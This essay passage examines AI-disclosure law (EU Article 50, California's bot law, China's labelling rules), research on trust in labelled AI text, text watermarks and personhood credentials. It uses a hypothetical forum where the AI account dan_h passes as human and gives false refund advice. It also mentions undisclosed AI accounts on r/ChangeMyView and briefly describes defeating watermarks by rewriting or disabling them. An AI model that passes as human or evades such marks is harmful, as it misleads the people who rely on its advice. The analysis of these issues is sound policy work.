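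The rule also has gaps. The company doesn't have to disclose the AI if one of its employees properly reviews the AI's draft and posts it, even without changes. Systems built and used only for scientific research are exempt, although research ethics rules still apply.

Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone affected can complain to the authorities, but the tenant would first have to suspect that dan_h was an AI. A forum that only hosts the posts has no duty under Article 50 to look for bots. A small company that uses disposable accounts may therefore face little risk.

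California has had a narrower law since 2019. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids passing a bot off as human to deceive people about the content of its messages, but only if the aim is to promote a sale or influence a vote. Dan_h's invented refund would probably be covered if the company used it to attract customers. The AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView probably would not have been, since they were not selling anything or campaigning in an election.

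According to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), California's bot law defines a bot as an automated account where all or substantially all of the posts are not the work of a person, and exempts online platforms. A bill to amend the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

### The penalty for admitting AI use

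People often trust someone less when that person discloses using AI in their work. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports this effect in 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann think trust falls because using AI seems a less legitimate way to do the work.

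Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann found that the loss was smaller, but did not disappear, among people who liked technology and considered AI accurate.

In an article for the University of Arizona, they add that people who stay silent about using AI and are later exposed lose even more trust than those who disclose it. Whether silence preserves more trust than disclosure therefore depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose that admitting AI use lowers trust by 10 points and being exposed lowers it by 15. If the probability of exposure is q, silence lowers trust by 15q points on average, which is less than 10 when q is below two thirds. Readers often do little better than chance at recognising AI text, so many people can expect a much lower risk than that.

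Writers may even gain from using AI when readers don't notice it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had thousands of readers judge political opinions without telling them which ones AI had helped to write. AI-assisted writers seemed more confident and better educated. The more the AI changed how writers came across, the more readers trusted them and the more persuasive they found the text.

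If two people use AI equally and only one admits it, readers will tend to trust the honest one less. A disclosure rule that only honest people follow can therefore shift trust from them to people who hide their AI use.

The penalty does not always apply, however. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), experts in machine learning trusted research abstracts more when they came with information about AI involvement. When authorship was uncertain, these readers searched for robotic phrases and words such as "delve" instead of concentrating on the science. Many of them saw disclosure as part of good research practice, so they may have taken an admission of AI use as a sign of integrity.

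The general public may react differently, and results also vary by subject. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews studies from the United States, the Netherlands and Britain that found similar penalties in news but both positive and negative effects in advertising. Even in news, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only some disclosures lowered trust.

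Social norms may matter as much as the law. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers in which possible reasons for not disclosing AI use included judging it appropriate and seeing it as normal. Silence may look worse than an admission once everyone expects disclosure, but until then each person who discloses takes a risk that others can avoid by staying silent.

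### Marks and labels on content

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI output so that software can recognise it, and to provide a way to detect the mark. For text, the mark can be a watermark, a pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has announced such a watermark for future Claude models. The watermark can indicate how likely it is that Claude helped write a text, but not who used Claude.

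One simple watermark uses a secret rule to divide the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Suppose 65% of the words in a watermarked text come from the favoured half, compared with 50% in ordinary text. A watermarked text of 150 words would have about 98 favoured words, and about one in 8,000 ordinary texts of that length would have at least 98 by chance. A watermarked text of 40 words would have 26 favoured words, and about one in 25 ordinary texts of that length would have at least 26.

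A short text is therefore much weaker evidence. A stronger pattern would be easier to detect but would harm the writing. Uuk reports that the experts who drafted the EU's voluntary code for marking AI content discussed a length threshold with providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Dan_h's reply of a few sentences may well be shorter than that. A company that wanted to hide its AI could also rewrite the text, or use a downloadable model and turn the watermark off.

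Readers can't see a watermark, so the law requires visible labels in some cases. Companies and other professional users must label deepfakes and AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, as at a newspaper. Article 50 doesn't require private individuals to label deepfakes they post for purely personal reasons. Even if everyone obeyed the law, much AI content would therefore have no visible label.

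China's rules give platforms a larger role. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must add hidden information to AI-generated files and, in many cases, a label that people can see or hear. Users who post AI content must declare it. Platforms must label content as AI-generated if the hidden information identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if they find other signs.

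In principle, these notices help readers decide how much to trust content, because they distinguish a suspected source from a confirmed one. But users can ask a provider for content without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. Platforms also don't have to run AI detectors, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, a translation of an article by the regulator Yu Yonghe.

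Yu writes that in the first four months, major AI services labelled more than 150 billion items and major platforms flagged 220 million. These figures don't show what share of posted AI content had a label, because people never post most of what chatbots write for them. In an official survey, 76.4% of internet users had noticed more labels and 60% said the labels helped them recognise AI content, but the survey did not test whether they had become better at recognising it.

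Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that the authorities also ran a campaign that removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts. The campaign targeted false information, impersonation and other misuse, so these figures don't measure how well people obey the labelling rules either.

### What readers do with AI labels

AI labels can make readers slightly more doubtful, but that doubt seems to have few further effects. In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 British adults an article on universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated it.

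The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also made people less interested in the policy, but it had no significant effect on their support for it or on their concern about misinformation in general.

Some participants first read that AI can write like a person and that more and more news articles are written with it. Reading this weakened the label's effect on perceived accuracy, although Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. At the time, more than half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the label may have surprised people less once they knew AI-written news was common. If so, the label's effect may be smaller today.

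Gallegos and colleagues found that labels did not make policy messages less persuasive or change how accurate participants thought they were. Hedrih reports that 92% of the participants believed the label they saw, so disbelief can't explain the result. The label's wording may explain some of the difference between the studies, because Gallegos and colleagues attributed the messages to "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", which sounds more competent than plain ChatGPT. Older participants, however, reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

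Neither experiment compared accurate AI texts with inaccurate ones, so neither can show whether labels improve sensitivity. A label that makes readers doubt accurate and inaccurate AI texts equally changes only their response bias towards AI. On the invented forum, where AIs are right 40% of the time, a tenant who sees an AI label should lower their trust in the account from 0.80 to 0.40. A drop of four percentage points would be far too small. But if the AIs were as accurate as the people, any drop would be a mistake.

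### When a missing label looks like proof

Labels also affect how people read unlabelled text. Wang and colleagues note that readers may take unlabelled AI text for human writing and trust it more, even when it is wrong. Their experiment did not test this, but the invented forum shows how it could happen.

Suppose companies label only some of the AIs they run on the forum, so the unlabelled accounts are the 80 people and the rest of the 20 AIs. As more AIs are labelled, an unlabelled account is more likely to belong to a person. A careful tenant allows for the unlabelled AIs, while a naive tenant assumes that every unlabelled account is human and trusts it at 0.90. Both trust labelled AIs at 0.40. The table shows both tenants' Brier scores, where lower is better.

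| AIs with labels | Trust that unlabelled accounts deserve | Careful tenant's score | Naive tenant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.170 |
| 2 of 20 | 0.81 | 0.157 | 0.165 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.82 | 0.153 | 0.160 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.84 | 0.142 | 0.145 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

The careful tenant benefits from every label. If fewer than four of the 20 AIs have labels, the naive tenant is worse off than someone who trusts every account at 0.80 on a forum without labels. A few labels can therefore do harm if they make people believe that every AI is labelled.

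Even when labels help on average, they increase trust in the AIs that remain hidden. If 15 of the 20 AIs had labels, the appropriate level of trust in unlabelled accounts would be 0.87. A tenant who needs a level of 0.85 to act on advice would have ignored every account before labelling, but would now follow the unlabelled ones, including the five hidden AIs. Those five probably belong to the least honest companies, so they may give worse advice than the labelled ones.

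Many people would probably not suspect AI at first, just as Zhu and Molnar's email readers didn't when nobody mentioned it. A site could reduce this problem by saying that the source of unlabeled posts is unknown.

### How a personhood credential works

In the 2024 paper *Personhood credentials*, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without saying which one. It must meet two conditions: an issuer gives each person no more than one credential, and neither issuers nor websites can use it to track what the holder does on different sites. It could work as follows:

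1. The tenant goes to an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that the tenant is a real person who has not already enrolled.
2. The tenant's phone creates a long secret number. The issuer certifies the number without seeing it.
3. When the tenant joins the forum, the phone uses the secret and the forum's name to compute a pseudonym: pseudonym = H(secret, forum name). H is a one-way function, which always gives the same result for the same inputs but is practically impossible to reverse.
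4. The phone sends the forum this pseudonym and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the pseudonym comes from a certified secret, but reveals nothing else about the secret.
5. The forum checks the proof and makes sure that no other account already has the same pseudonym.

If the tenant tries to open a second account, the phone will produce the same pseudonym and the forum can refuse it. On another website, the phone will produce an unrelated pseudonym because the site's name is different, so the two sites can't use the pseudonyms to link the accounts. The number of accounts a person can open depends on how many issuers the forum accepts, because someone with credentials from three accepted issuers could open three accounts.

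The credential makes agreement between accounts more informative, since a company that wants five verified accounts to back up dan_h would need credentials from five people. But the credential doesn't show that its holder is honest or knows any tenancy law.

Few people use proof-of-human schemes so far. The best known is World, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. It scans people's irises so that nobody can enrol twice. World reported about 12 million verified people in May 2025, a tiny share of all internet users. Authorities in Spain, Kenya and Hong Kong have at times ordered it to stop scanning.

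EU countries must offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. The wallets are mainly for confirming who someone is, or a fact such as their age, not for limiting people to one anonymous account per site. The European Commission suggests that the wallets could also hold proof of an AI agent's identity and permissions. Neither Article 50 nor California's bot law requires a forum to check that its members are human.

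### Borrowed credentials and people without one

A person can lend or sell a credential, as people already sell verified accounts at companies that hire workers to train AI. Suppose a credential rents for $20 a month. A spammer who needs 1,000 accounts would pay $20,000 a month, which might make the scheme unprofitable, but a company that earns $100 from each new customer could afford one convincing account. Credentials are therefore better at preventing large numbers of fake accounts than at stopping a single one like dan_h.

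Issuers can make credentials harder to rent out by having them expire and asking holders to verify themselves again in person. But this also makes credentials harder to keep for people who live far from an office or have trouble travelling. Others may have no identity documents or suitable phone, or may not trust any issuer. People without a credential lose access to sites that require one, and when many honest users have one, they also look more suspicious than before, just as unconfirmed people did when the tenants' association vouched for some of the forum's members.

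The cryptography protects privacy when people use the credential, but the issuer may still know who has enrolled and may hold sensitive data, such as iris scans. Websites can also sometimes recognise people by their internet address or writing style. An issuer that can refuse or withdraw credentials has power over who may speak, especially if it is the only issuer and many sites require a credential. Competing issuers would reduce this power, but would also let people collect more credentials.

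Even an honest holder may post text that an AI wrote. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and an AI wrote a paragraph for them from their input. They could edit it until it reflected their opinion, but they made changes only 23% of the time, and most of those were minor. They preferred the AI's version to a paragraph of their own in 63% of cases.

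The AI made the writers seem more politically extreme, although most said they would not want that. Warning another group of writers about such changes did not make them edit more. The AI also made writers seem more alike. Five people verified as human who all used the same chatbot could therefore seem like confident, well-educated advisers while repeating the same mistake.

These writers had given the AI an opinion of their own to start from, but a person paid to post for a deposit-claims company might not have one. A credential lets a forum hold someone answerable for a post by banning them permanently, but it doesn't show who wrote the post or whether the credential's holder read it.

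### Which measures improve discrimination

Disclosure can help people decide whom to trust if they also see how reliable AIs are. In the partner-selection games, players who saw accurate labels learned over several rounds to trust the generous bots more. A single label on a news article gives readers no such feedback, and the evidence so far suggests it mostly makes them a little more doubtful. Admitting to using AI mainly lowers trust in the person who admits it.

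A credential gives the tenant no direct information about whether advice is right, but it can make an account's track record more useful. Suppose the forum has four reliable accounts, each right 90% of the time, for every unreliable one that is right 40% of the time. The tenant trusts a new account at 0.80. If the account then gets only two of its first five checked claims right, the odds that it is reliable change from 4 to 1 to:

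4 × (0.9² × 0.1³) / (0.4² × 0.6³) ≈ 0.09

The account now has about a 9% chance of being reliable, and the tenant should give its next claim only a 44% chance of being right. If all five claims had been right, that chance would have been almost 90%.

Without credentials, the company behind a bad account can close it and open a new one at 0.80. If credentials limit each person to one account, the company must find another credential holder or keep the poor record. But somebody still has to check what happened to tenants who followed the account's advice, and the forum has to show the results next to the account's name.
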